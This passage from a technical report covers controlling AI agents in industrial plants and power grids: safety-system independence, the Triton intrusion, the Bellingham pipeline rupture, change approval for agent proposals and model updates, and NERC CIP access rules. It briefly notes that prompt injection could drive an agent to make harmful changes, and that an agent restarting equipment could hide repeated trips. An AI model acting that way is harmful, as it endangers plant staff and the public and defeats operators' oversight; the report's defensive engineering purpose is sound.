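A validator can also reduce the demands, but owners must be careful about how much credit they give it. HSE and AIChE both use a failure probability of 0.1 for an ordinary control system. A validator built to the same standard would cut the agent's extra demands from 2 to 0.2 a year. Total demands would then be 0.3 a year, giving 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015 accidents a year, still three times the original figure.

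If the agent adds more than 0.1 demands a year, it will more than double the original risk. To stay within this limit, an agent that makes a decision every five minutes must cause no more than about one demand per million decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 30 years in which the agent caused no demands. Thirty very similar plants could supply the same evidence in one year if the model and its tools stayed the same.

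An agent may also prevent demands on the safety system, as the agents in OperAItor did, so the owner needs to know its net effect on how often demands occur. The OperAItor scenarios were not designed to measure how often an agent causes problems during normal operation.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report, classifies AI by how it is used. Level A covers AI inside a safety system, and Level B covers AI that helps to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by raising or lowering the demand rate. Level D covers AI that is segregated, and its behaviour controlled, well enough that it has no effect on the safety function.

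An agent that can write setpoints usually belongs in Level C, even if it has no connection to the safety system, because its setpoints can affect how often that system has to act (the demand rate). A supplier who claims Level D because the networks are separate has overlooked this effect. The level matters because the report identifies no suitable set of requirements at Levels A to C for AI that existing methods cannot adequately verify.

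### What independence requires

HSE requires protective systems to be "sufficiently independent" of the control system. For a plant with an agent, an owner can check five parts:

- Sensors: the trip has its own sensor and its own connection to the process, so that one blocked pipe cannot mislead both systems.
- Logic: a separate controller or relay decides when to trip, so a change to the control program cannot alter the decision.
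- Valves and breakers: the trip has its own means of stopping the process. HSE warns owners not to assume that a control valve can also shut off a flow completely.
- Power and other supplies: losing electricity, compressed air or cooling water must not disable the trip.
- Engineering access: separate workstations, accounts and permissions govern changes to the safety system.

The supplies that a safety system depends on are easy to overlook when setting an agent's permissions. A reactor's emergency cooling may use the same water pumps as the rest of the site. An agent that turns those pumps down to save energy could disable the emergency cooling without any access to the safety system. HSE treats every supply that a safety function needs as part of that function, so the agent's list of permitted commands should exclude any that affect these supplies.

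Engineers avoid this dependence where they can by using fail-safe designs. For example, a spring can close a valve when the air supply fails, so losing the air causes a trip instead of preventing one. Emergency cooling cannot work this way because it needs a continuous flow of water.

A second layer of protection helps much less if even a small fraction of failures disable both layers. Two independent devices that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail on the same demand once in 10,000. If a tenth of each device's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same bad maintenance procedure, both will fail about once in 1,000.

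### How plants lose independence

A plant can start with separate systems and connect them later for convenience. For example, engineers may put the safety controller on the plant network to show its readings on the operators' screens, and that connection may also allow changes to its program. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems can alter safety functions or take processor time away from urgent tasks. It advises owners to consider whether a system meant only for monitoring could do more than monitor when it fails. Even without write access, an agent that reads a controller too often could take processor time away from the controller's urgent tasks.

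A technician testing a sensor may have to put its trip in maintenance bypass to keep the plant running, which deliberately removes that protection. If the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005, bypassing it for 44 hours a year makes it unavailable for another 0.5% of the time, which doubles the PFD. HSE expects owners to authorise, record and review these bypasses. An agent should have no permission to set a bypass, and software outside the agent should suspend the agent's write access to the affected process while a bypass is active.

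Separate sensors and controllers don't help if one agent makes the same mistake in both programs. Suppose the tank has two level sensors that measure up to 6 metres, but the agent that writes the control and trip programs assumes a range of 5 metres. Both programs then read a true level of 4.2 metres as 3.5, so the pump stops at 4.2 metres instead of 3.5. Operators might not notice, because the tank still fills and empties. But the trip set for 4.5 metres would act only at 5.4 metres, above the rim.

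A different team should therefore write the safety program, working from the hazard analysis rather than from the control program. If that team uses an AI agent, this is still a Level B use of AI and needs its own assessment.

"Smart" sensors can cause the same problem after installation, because engineers can change their range over the network. HSE suggests using them without remote setting as one way to prevent this.

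### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, altered safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. An indictment alleges that the intruders designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

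The first sign came in June, when a safety controller shut down part of the plant. E&E News reports that Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped, although operators saw nothing wrong on their screens. Investigators then found the malware, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

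The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The protection worked because the intruders' mistakes caused an anomaly that the controllers could detect.

The networks were not separate enough to stop the intruders from moving from the company's office network through the plant network to the safety system. The intruders could overwrite only controllers whose physical key was in the "program" position, and E&E News reports that they compromised at least six. SecurityWeek quotes a US government warning that degrading the control and safety systems together could harm people, property or the environment.

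An agent with the same access as the human intruders in this case could make a harmful change by mistake or through prompt injection. The FBI advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the safety systems' engineering workstations to any other network. A programming agent that relies on a cloud model cannot run on a workstation isolated in this way. If an agent needs readings from the safety system, a unidirectional gateway can supply them.

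The FBI also recommends auditing the controllers' keys and showing operators an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises removing the key and keeping it secure, which means no command from an agent can turn it.

The June shutdown shows the danger of dismissing an unexplained trip as an equipment fault. That mistake becomes more tempting if an agent makes trips more common. Vyas and colleagues advise logging each of an agent's proposals with the information behind it, the validator's verdict and the outcome. These logs would help investigators determine whether the agent contributed to a trip.

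### Programmable, hardwired and mechanical protection

Triton could alter the safety controllers because they were programmable. Some other forms of protection have no program to change.

| Protection | Main advantage | What an agent could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable safety system | Handles complex conditions and tests itself | Its program, limits or bypasses, if it has access | Software errors and unauthorised changes |
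| Hardwired trip or interlock | Its wiring fixes its logic | Nothing in the logic | Handles few conditions and is slow to modify |
| Relief valve or overflow pipe | Needs no software and usually no power | Nothing in the device | Responds to one condition and can stick, block or be too small |

A float switch in the tank could be wired directly to the contactor, the heavy switch that connects the pump to its power supply. When the water lifts the float, the contactor opens and the pump stops, however many times an agent sends "start". HSE considers it normally practicable for a trip signal to act directly on the final contactor. It urges caution about sending trips through networked motor controls, because engineers cannot easily predict how those controls will fail.

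Programmable protection can still be a reasonable choice. A furnace may need its fuel pressure, air flow and flame checked in a particular order, which would take a large and error-prone set of relays. A programmable system can also compare its sensors' readings and report a failed sensor before the protection is next needed. In the Triton case, the controllers' own checks exposed the malware.

Combining different technologies often works best, because they are less likely to share a fault. HSE gives relief valves as an example of this diversity, which nuclear regulators also use to guard against shared software failures. On a vessel that could burst, a programmable trip might stop the heating at one pressure, and a relief valve might open at a higher one. The valve works by a spring, which an agent could not alter even if it had altered the trip.

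An agent that cannot change a relief valve could still change the process so that the valve is no longer adequate. Engineers size a relief valve for particular events, such as a loss of cooling at a given production rate. If the agent raises production beyond that rate, the valve may open correctly and still release too little gas. An owner should therefore base the agent's limits on the assumptions used to design the protection. These limits may be tighter than the range the control system accepts.

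### Harm that protection does not prevent

The Bureau of Indian Standards' document defines a safety function as addressing one specific hazardous event. The tank's trip prevents an overflow, but it does not stop the agent from starting and stopping the pump 20 times an hour. The motor might overheat while the level stays between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, so the owner would need a separate limit on how often the pump may start.

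If the trip stops the pump, the tank won't overflow, but the town has only the water left in the tank until someone resets the trip. A safe state for equipment can be dangerous for people who depend on that equipment, such as hospital patients, so an owner may need a reserve supply as well as a shutdown.

Protection may also be missing for hazards that nobody has analysed. HSE gives the example of a batch chemical mixing system, where the wrong quantities could cause an unintended reaction. Engineers may have analysed the errors the old program could make, but an agent that adjusts recipes could try a combination they never considered. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and tells owners to include these failures in existing safety procedures.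 The analysis for an agent should cover at least wrong, late and missing commands, and sequences of commands that are each acceptable alone.

A generator's protection may have to disconnect it to prevent damage even when the grid needs its output, so a correct trip can contribute to a blackout. During the Iberian blackout, each plant that disconnected pushed the voltage higher and caused further trips. An agent that provokes trips at several power stations could therefore cause a blackout even if every protective device worked correctly.

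Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring two of three sensors to agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false reading, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false trip is about 0.03%, compared with about 2% if either of two sensors can cause a trip. Requiring agreement does not prevent a trip when the dangerous condition is real, so the grid's owner has to limit the agent's ability to create that condition, for example by restricting how far and how fast it can change the combined output of several power stations.

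## Approving changes to control logic and to the agent

Even protective limits sometimes have to change, for example when a plant raises its output or replaces a sensor. Plants that handle dangerous chemicals use management of change (MOC), a procedure for formally reviewing and approving changes to a hazardous process before they take effect. Regulators wrote the procedure for changes that people propose, a few at a time. An agent can propose far more, and each new version of the agent is arguably a change too.

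### What the procedure requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires MOC for processes that contain listed chemicals above set quantities, and for most that contain at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the rule as it stood in August 2026. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. For any other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to:

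1. Describe the change and its technical basis.
2. Assess its effect on safety and health.
3. Set how long it will last.
4. Obtain the authorisation that the site's procedure requires.
5. Update the safety information and operating procedures.
6. Inform and train the people whose work it affects.
7. Carry out a safety review before start-up, if the change is significant enough to alter the safety information.

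The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a matching rule, whose management-of-change text in the eCFR is almost identical. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed amendments to the wider programme in February. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), so owners should check which text is in force.

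IEC 61511 also requires the owner of a safety instrumented system to analyse how a modification would affect safety before making it. If the modification would affect safety, the owner has to return to the earliest design stage that it affects. For a new trip limit, that is usually the specification of what the trip must do.

### Raising a tank's trip limit

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant has a trip that closes the inlet valve when the level reaches 80%. False trips keep interrupting production, so an agent that reviews the plant's records proposes raising the limit to 90%. If the inlet valve sticks when the trip acts, somebody has to close another valve by hand, and the designers allowed 15 minutes for this. With a trip limit of *L* percent and a fill rate of *r* percent a minute, the time before the tank overflows is

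*t* = (100 − *L*) / *r*

The tank fills at 1% a minute, so the proposed limit would cut the time available from 20 minutes to 10, which is less than the design requires. The highest acceptable limit is 85%, or 83% if the sensor can read two points too low.

The agent may have reasoned well from the records it had. They could show dozens of trips and no spills, which would make the limit look needlessly strict, but they would not include a stuck valve if no valve had stuck yet. The 15-minute assumption appears only in the hazard analysis. The table shows how the review would go.

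| Step | Question for this proposal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why do the false trips happen? | The sensor is noisy, or the usual level is too close to 80% |
| Safety | Is there still time to respond? | No, 10 minutes remain and the design needs 15 |
| Duration | Would a temporary change be acceptable? | No, the time would be too short for as long as it lasted |
| Authorisation | Who has to agree? | Operations, maintenance and safety staff |
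| Documents | Where does the old limit appear? | Safety information, operating procedures, trip settings |
| Training | Who relies on the 20 minutes? | The operators who would close the valve by hand |
| Review before start-up | Does the trip act at the approved level? | A test has to confirm it |

Reviewers should reject the proposal because of the second row. Based on the first row, repairing the sensor or lowering the usual level instead might stop the false trips without reducing the time available to respond.

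An agent with write access could change the limit while the plant was running, so the owner could not delay start-up until the review was complete. The owner can instead require staff to finish the training and review before anyone loads the new value. OSHA's guidance in the eCFR recommends a time limit for temporary changes, because such changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent. Software can alert operators when the time is up, or restore the old value itself if that is safe in the plant's current state.

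### The Bellingham pipeline rupture

Routine work on a live control system contributed to a fatal accident in Bellingham, Washington, on 10 June 1999. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), describes how a pipeline owned by the Olympic Pipe Line Company burst and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which flowed into a creek and caught fire. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

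Shortly before 3 p.m., an employee began adding records for pump vibration data to the SCADA system's database of past readings, working on the computer that was running the pipeline. At about 3:10, the database began to log errors. The employee checked the new records, found nothing wrong and left without telling the operators.

The operators were about to switch the gasoline to a different delivery point, which normally raises the pressure for a while. Just before 3:19, the system failed to carry out a command to start a pump that would have relieved the pressure. A valve downstream then closed automatically, and at about 3:28 the pipe burst. The backup computer had automatically copied the new records and did not work properly either. The system recovered after a supervisor deleted the records. Operators restarted the pipeline at about 4:15, unaware that it had burst, and Olympic estimated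 that a third of the gasoline escaped during the restart.

The database work was one of five causes that the NTSB identified. Excavators had gouged the pipe years earlier, and an undamaged pipe would probably have held. But the NTSB concluded that the operators could probably have prevented the pressure surge if the computers had kept responding.

The employee's task involved no setpoint, command or control program. An agent with permission only to add records to a plant's database could have made the same change, so permission to write data can be dangerous even when it gives no direct control of equipment.

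NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, an October 2002 letter to the federal pipeline regulator, called for pipeline companies to test SCADA changes on a separate off-line system first. The same precaution makes sense for an agent's changes, but it might not have been enough at Bellingham. Investigators could not reproduce the slowdown, even when testers entered faulty records on purpose. An owner should therefore also choose a quiet time for the change, warn the control room and make sure that staff can run the equipment without SCADA.

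Six months before the accident, Olympic's staff made a change that resembles the agent's trip proposal. A new relief valve was opening at 100 pounds per square inch because the supplier had configured it for low pressure. Without consulting the manual, the staff replaced a spring with an identical one and raised the setting to 700, which made the valve unreliable, though it passed a simple test afterwards. Over the next six months, high pressure closed the terminal's inlet valve 41 times, and Olympic never systematically investigated why. An agent that restarts equipment after each trip could hide such a pattern, so its software should count repeated trips and require an investigation after a set number.

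Federal rules require pipeline companies to coordinate with the control room on changes that could affect its operations. For hazardous liquids, eCFR's *Control room management* requires control-room representatives, managers and field staff to work together when they plan and make physical changes to equipment or its configuration. The gas rule in eCFR requires most companies with control rooms to seek the control room's participation before significant changes to the pipeline's hydraulics or configuration. Neither rule mentions AI. The general duty to coordinate could cover an update to an agent, but the specific steps in both rules mostly concern physical changes.

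### When a setpoint move becomes a change

An agent may move a setpoint every few minutes, and no plant can hold a review each time. OSHA's guidance lets operators adjust the process within the limits in the operating procedures as part of routine operation, but requires management-of-change (MOC) approval to operate outside them.

The same guidance says that changes in process technology can result from experimentation, new production rates, and new operating conditions meant to improve yield or quality. The purpose of an optimising agent may be to find such conditions. A move within the permitted range is therefore not always routine. It also matters whether engineers have already analysed the plant running that way. The table applies this test to five actions.

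| Agent's action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a level setpoint within its usual range | Routine | The operating procedure covers it |
| Runs a reactor at the top of its temperature range for weeks to raise yield | Change, the first time | Nobody has analysed long operation there |
| Raises the tank's fill rate from 1% to 1.5% a minute | Change | Only 13 minutes remain after a trip at 80% |
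| Silences an alarm for one shift | Temporary change | It needs a time limit and a check that the alarm is back |
| Edits a trip limit or control program | Change | OSHA's guidance lists both kinds |

The change to the fill rate is the easiest of these to miss because the agent never touches the trip. A faster fill still uses up the response time, just as the higher trip limit would.

### New models, prompts and tools

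OSHA's rule does not mention AI models, but its guidance in the eCFR counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes. Higher test scores would be a weak reason for a supplier to call a newer model a replacement in kind. A new pump can meet a specification for flow and pressure, but no comparable specification covers how a language model will respond to everything it might read. A model with a better average score may still behave worse in the few situations that matter most at a particular plant.

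Small changes to an agent can have large effects, as the rewritten prompt did in Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's simulated power cuts. An owner can match the review to the kind of change:

- For a new model version, engineers repeat all the acceptance tests, then run it in shadow use beside the old version before giving it write access.
- For a new prompt, they repeat the same tests, because nobody can reliably predict the effect of a reworded instruction by reading it.
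- A new tool that can write needs a full hazard review. A read-only tool needs less, but reviewers should check what text it brings in and how heavily it loads the control system.
- Changes to the validator's rules need a full hazard review, since they alter what the agent can do to the plant.

Under the guidance, a checklist and one authorised reviewer are enough when a change's impact is "minor and well understood". A corrected spelling mistake in a prompt might qualify after the tests, but a new model version rarely would.

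An agent's behaviour also depends on the maintenance notes and alarm messages it reads, which change daily. Nobody can put each note through management of change (MOC), so the checks on individual commands have to cover this variation.

A cloud vendor might update a model without changing its name, so the contract should require the vendor to notify the owner of changes and keep the old version available until the owner has reviewed the new one. Software can also record the model's version identifier with every answer and withdraw the agent's write access if the identifier differs from the approved one. Running a fixed set of test questions each day may reveal a change that the identifier does not show.

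Introducing an agent may also change people's jobs. The law firm article *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when staffing and other organisational changes need management-of-change analysis. If an owner plans to have one operator per shift instead of two because an agent will sort the alarms, reviewers should ask whether one person could cope when the agent fails.

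### When proposals outnumber reviewers

Suppose two engineers each have 40 hours a week for reviews, and each review takes four hours. They can complete 20 reviews a week. An agent that makes one proposal an hour, around the clock, produces 168 a week, so the backlog grows by 148 a week. To keep up, the engineers would have to cut each review to about 29 minutes, and they might well miss the 15-minute assumption in a hazard analysis.

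Even careful reviewers can miss interactions between changes. If engineers approve 20 changes in a week after comparing each with the plant as it was on Monday, nobody has considered any of the 190 possible pairs together.

The owner can cap the number of proposals the agent has open at once. Expired proposals should count as rejected. Grouping proposals by cause also helps, since ten requests to raise different limits may all come from one faulty sensor. A second language model could check proposals for missing information, but using it to approve changes would remove the human review that the queue was meant to provide.

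The pipeline rules in the eCFR require companies to monitor each control-room operator's workload at least once a year, to make sure operators have time to respond to alarms. An agent could overload an operator with requests in an afternoon, so a plant that uses an agent needs to measure operator workload continuously.

### Who signs

OSHA's rule requires a site's procedure to address authorisation but does not specify who must sign. OSHA's guidance suggests that complex changes may need approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. An agent can gather evidence and draft the form, but the employer holds the legal duties, so a named person with the power to refuse should approve the change.

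An update to the agent may need two signatures, one from an engineer who understands the reactor and one from someone who can judge the model's test results, because the same person may not be able to do both. A vendor can supply evidence but does not know the plant's hazards well enough to provide either signature.

An approval should apply to one exact version of a program, prompt or model, and software should check that the version being loaded matches it. The record also has to show who loaded it. At Olympic, all authorised computer users shared one login with full administrator rights, so investigators could not tell from the system's records who had done what. An agent that works through an engineer's account would create the same problem.

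### Pre-approved operating envelopes

Engineers can avoid reviewing every action by approving an operating envelope, a set of conditions within which the agent may act freely. They analyse the whole envelope once, and a validator enforces its boundaries. This gives the agent the same kind of freedom that OSHA's guidance gives operators, and lets reviewers focus on proposals to go outside the envelope.

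An envelope is only as good as the analysis behind it, and later changes can invalidate that analysis. Suppose engineers allow the agent to fill the chemical tank at up to 1.33% a minute, which leaves 15 minutes after a trip at 80%. A year later, other engineers raise the trip to 85%, which leaves 15 minutes at the usual rate of 1%. Each decision is sound on its own, but with both in force the agent can cut the response time to 11 minutes. The validator should therefore enforce the condition that matters,

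(100 − *L*) / *r* ≥ 15

instead of a separate range for each value. Reviewers of any later change also need to check which envelopes depend on the equipment involved. This becomes difficult with many variables, because the worst case may lie at any combination of their limits or somewhere in between.

Human operators often keep a process well away from its limits, while an optimiser tends to push towards them because production is often cheapest there. Years without an accident under human operators may therefore be little evidence that an envelope is safe in the conditions where the agent will spend most of its time. Engineers can start with a narrow envelope and widen it through MOC as they collect data near its edges. They should also give the envelope an expiry date, because a worn pump or a different raw material can make old limits unsafe.

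A well-designed envelope can make model updates easier to approve. If the hazard analysis assumes that the agent may choose any permitted values, in any order and as fast as the validator allows, the analysis does not depend on which model makes the choices. Engineers still have to test each new version, because a version that makes worse choices within the envelope could cause more trips and so place more demands on the safety system.

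## Access rules for power grids, pipelines and water systems

An owner that approves an agent under its own procedures can still break the law by connecting it. In North America, the strictest access rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes binding in the United States.

Suppose a transmission utility wants an agent to manage voltage. Every five minutes, a language model in a vendor's cloud reads measurements from the control centre, then changes transformer settings and switches capacitors through the utility's energy management system. No CIP standard in force bans AI or cloud services by name. But the utility must show that the agent meets each requirement, and many requirements were written for devices on the utility's premises and human users.

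### Classifying the agent

CIP-002 requires utilities to rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines which other requirements apply. A device is in scope if, within 15 minutes, its loss or misuse would harm equipment the grid needs to operate reliably. Having a backup does not exempt it. The voltage agent is in scope because a bad command could take effect within seconds. It would rate as high impact at a large transmission control centre and usually as medium at a smaller one.

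When a model runs in the cloud, it is difficult to identify the device to which the standards apply. Folkerth (2026), a member of the team drafting NERC's cloud rules, explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that the standards protect a "programmable electronic device", while a cloud provider sells a service. The model may run on different servers from one request to the next, and the utility cannot list or inspect them.

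Two designs avoid this problem. The utility can run the model on its own servers in the control centre and protect them like the rest of the high-impact system. Or it can leave the model in the cloud, use it only for advice, and have an operator enter any change by hand. In the second design, the utility could argue that the agent cannot affect equipment by itself within 15 minutes, though an auditor might disagree if operators accepted every suggestion without checking.

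### Vetting, training and access

CIP-004 covers people. Before someone gets electronic access to a high-impact system, the utility must confirm their identity, check seven years of criminal history and train them in security. It must repeat the training at least every 15 months and end a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours.

An agent has no criminal history to check, and giving it the training would serve no purpose. It makes more sense to vet the people who control it. A vendor's engineer who can rewrite the agent's prompt or use its password can influence the grid as much as an operator can. But a cloud provider may have thousands of staff with some access to its machines, and the utility cannot vet them all. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2023-09* (2025) record that the drafters once favoured exempting outside cloud staff whom the utility had not authorised. They later abandoned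 that draft.

An agent can also give its users access they don't otherwise have. If it can read every network diagram, an employee without permission to see one can ask the agent to describe it. The agent therefore needs its own account with a named owner, and the software around it has to check each user's permissions before the agent answers.

### The electronic perimeter and remote access

CIP-005 requires a defined perimeter around the networks of high- and medium-impact systems. Traffic may cross it only at identified access points, which must block any connection without a documented reason. A person connecting from outside must go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code.

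The definition of interactive remote access covers sessions that a person starts and excludes communication between systems. The voltage agent sends commands without a person, so it may fall outside the stricter rule, even though it chooses its actions much as a remote operator would. The rules on vendors' remote access cover both kinds of connection and require the utility to be able to see and disable active sessions.

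In a safer design, a computer inside the perimeter fetches proposals from the cloud, and the cloud cannot open a connection inwards. A validator inside the perimeter checks each proposal. This limits what an intruder in the vendor's cloud could do, but the access rules probably still apply to the agent if approved proposals reach equipment automatically.

### Configuration and information

CIP-010 requires utilities to record each system's baseline configuration: its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. For high-impact systems, they must test changes to the baseline before making them and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

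*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can replace a cloud model without altering any item on that list. The firm's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* proposes events that should reopen an approval, including a new model version, wider permissions and the removal of a human approval step. These are the firm's suggestions, not FERC's. A utility that runs the model locally can add the model file, prompt and list of tools to its baseline so that the ordinary checks cover them.

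Information-protection rules are less of an obstacle to using the cloud than they used to be. CIP-011 requires utilities to protect information that could help someone gain access to a control system or threaten its security, such as a detailed network diagram. A single voltage reading does not normally qualify. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, a revision of CIP-004 that took effect in January 2024 removed provisions that had unintentionally kept protected information out of the cloud. Most utilities still hold back because they lack guidance on the evidence they would need from a cloud provider.

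A utility can store encrypted files with a cloud provider without sharing the key, so the provider's staff can't read them. Encryption doesn't give the same protection with a language model, because the model has to process readable text. The utility can remove protected details before sending the prompt, but the agent may need some of them to do its job.

### Vendors and network monitoring

CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing supply-chain risk when it buys products or services for high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover several topics, including notice of security incidents, disclosure of vulnerabilities and checks that software is genuine. The plan works best for new purchases. If a vendor switches on an AI feature in an update to an existing control system, the utility may not have bought anything, so the procurement process may never start.

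Contracts with cloud vendors can fill some of the gap. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists terms that utilities may need, including audit rights, log retention, oversight of subcontractors and openness about changes. The choice of supplier may also raise legal questions. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* reports that an order signed in August declared a national emergency over foreign-produced grid equipment and also covered software and vendors' remote access. A utility considering a foreign model should find out whether the order applies to that model.

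CIP-015 adds monitoring inside the perimeter to catch intruders who have already got past the firewall. FERC approved the first version in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it to the systems that control electronic and physical access, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025). FERC approved the second version in August 2026. Compliance phases in over several years.

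Monitoring software flags unusual traffic, and an agent that can query any device will produce a lot of it. If the agent is allowed only one write path and a short list of devices to read, anything else it does stands out. The software still cannot detect a command that looks normal but is wrong for the situation.

### Certified operators

Separate NERC standards govern the people who run the grid. PER-003 requires transmission operators to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through training. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who remains responsible for the work.

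Software cannot hold the certificate, so an agent cannot replace the certified operator. The requirement still allows automation, since automatic generation control already sends commands every few seconds in control rooms that certified operators run. A utility could treat the voltage agent as another tool under the operator's authority if the operator can see what the agent is doing, stop it and take over. PER-003 does not define how many decisions an agent may make before the operator is responsible in name only.

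Adding the agent also changes the operator's job. PER-005 gives a utility six months to verify that its operators can perform a new or modified real-time task. Waiting that long would be unwise if the agent has write access, because operators need to be able to control the voltage manually from the first day.

### What NERC and FERC have published

FERC staff's October 2026 report on the year's CIP audits addressed AI tools but created no new standard. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* says auditors found the tools increasingly embedded in CIP networks and generally controlled, though utilities handled the tools' access differently. The staff tied this access to the CIP-004 requirements on authorising and revoking access and protecting information. Their examples were ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which are general assistants rather than grid controllers.

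NERC has published a nonbinding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, it describes a surge of research and new products alongside an increasingly complex power system. NERC's CIP Roadmap, released in January 2026, is more likely to lead to new rules. NERC asked the industry to rank 21 security risks for the roadmap and received 88 responses. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that a compromised cloud environment ranked eighth and attacks on AI tools eighteenth. The list did not include an agent making a harmful mistake without an attacker, and none of the standards changes Buchanan presents is specific to AI.

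The cloud rules are further along. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards for virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. The revisions mainly help utilities that own the machines. For third-party clouds, the drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to amend the existing standards, then gave up because too much would have to change.

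The team now proposes a parallel "100-series" that would set security objectives. Each utility would write a plan showing how its systems meet the objectives. Folkerth's outline would let a utility keep the old standards for systems without cloud components but require the new series for any system that has them. The voltage agent could then comply in principle, if its vendor supplied enough evidence.

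By August 2026, the team had posted four of the drafts for informal comment, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), and none was in force. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing the project. FERC must then approve the standards, and utilities need time to prepare. NERC submitted the virtualization standards in July 2024, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 2028 as their effective date. After a similar wait, the cloud standards would take effect in 2031, though FERC could move faster or let utilities adopt them early.

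On 1 December 2026, the US Department of Energy published a 244-page guide to cloud services in OT. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* notes that the guide is voluntary and disclaims any regulatory use, so it does not settle the CIP questions. The guide lists controls for cloud providers, which a utility could use to draw up questions for the agent's vendor.

The table separates what the rules rule out from what they leave open for a high-impact control centre in December 2026.

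| Proposal | Position under the rules in force |
|---|---|
| An agent replaces the certified operator | Not allowed |
| A cloud agent sends commands to equipment | Not banned by name, but the utility could hardly prove compliance |
| A local agent sends commands from inside the perimeter | Allowed if it meets the same requirements as other control software |
| A cloud agent reads protected information | Allowed with controls and evidence from the provider |
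| A cloud agent advises, using unprotected data | Largely outside CIP if it truly cannot act |
| A vendor changes the model but nothing in the baseline | Unaddressed |
| An agent with proper access makes poor decisions | Unaddressed by CIP, though the utility must still operate the grid reliably |

The last row matters most for safety. A local agent could pass every CIP audit and still choose bad voltages, because the standards deal with who and what can access the system.

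### Too strict and too narrow

Utilities and their advisers complain that the standards block useful tools. Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities and power producers cannot run grid systems in the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements. Folkerth gives two examples. On-premises security software is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. Some small companies already control generators from the cloud, and they face stricter rules as they grow past 1,500 MW, the medium-impact threshold.

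This argument is strong for security software but weaker for agents that send commands. A utility can already run a local agent or take advice from a cloud one. It loses only the convenience of giving a cloud model direct control, and no published trial shows that such control would make a transmission grid more reliable.

Others object that the standards leave too much unprotected. The law behind them excludes local distribution, according to the definition in FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). A town's electric utility could therefore connect a cloud agent to its neighbourhood switches without meeting any CIP requirement. State regulators may address this gap. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

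Small, "low-impact" systems on the bulk grid also have lighter duties. NERC found in its roadmap that these systems carry a growing share of operations, according to Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap*. FERC approved stronger protections for them in March 2026, but these are still much weaker than the rules for high-impact systems.

Systems rated low individually can also pose a large combined risk. In the 2026 audits, FERC staff found two arrangements in which a parent company or contractor controlled generation for several operators from one place. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems as low. An agent could create the same problem on a larger scale. If one vendor's agent ran 20 solar plants of 75 MW for 20 owners, it would control 1,500 MW, and a single faulty update could affect all of it.

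The two complaints can both be true because CIP ratings depend mainly on the size and role of the equipment. A large utility therefore struggles to use a cloud service for a modest task, while a small one can hand over full control. An owner not subject to the strict rules can still adopt the parts that suit an agent, especially a separate account, a single access point and a way to cut off the vendor's access.

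### Pipelines and water

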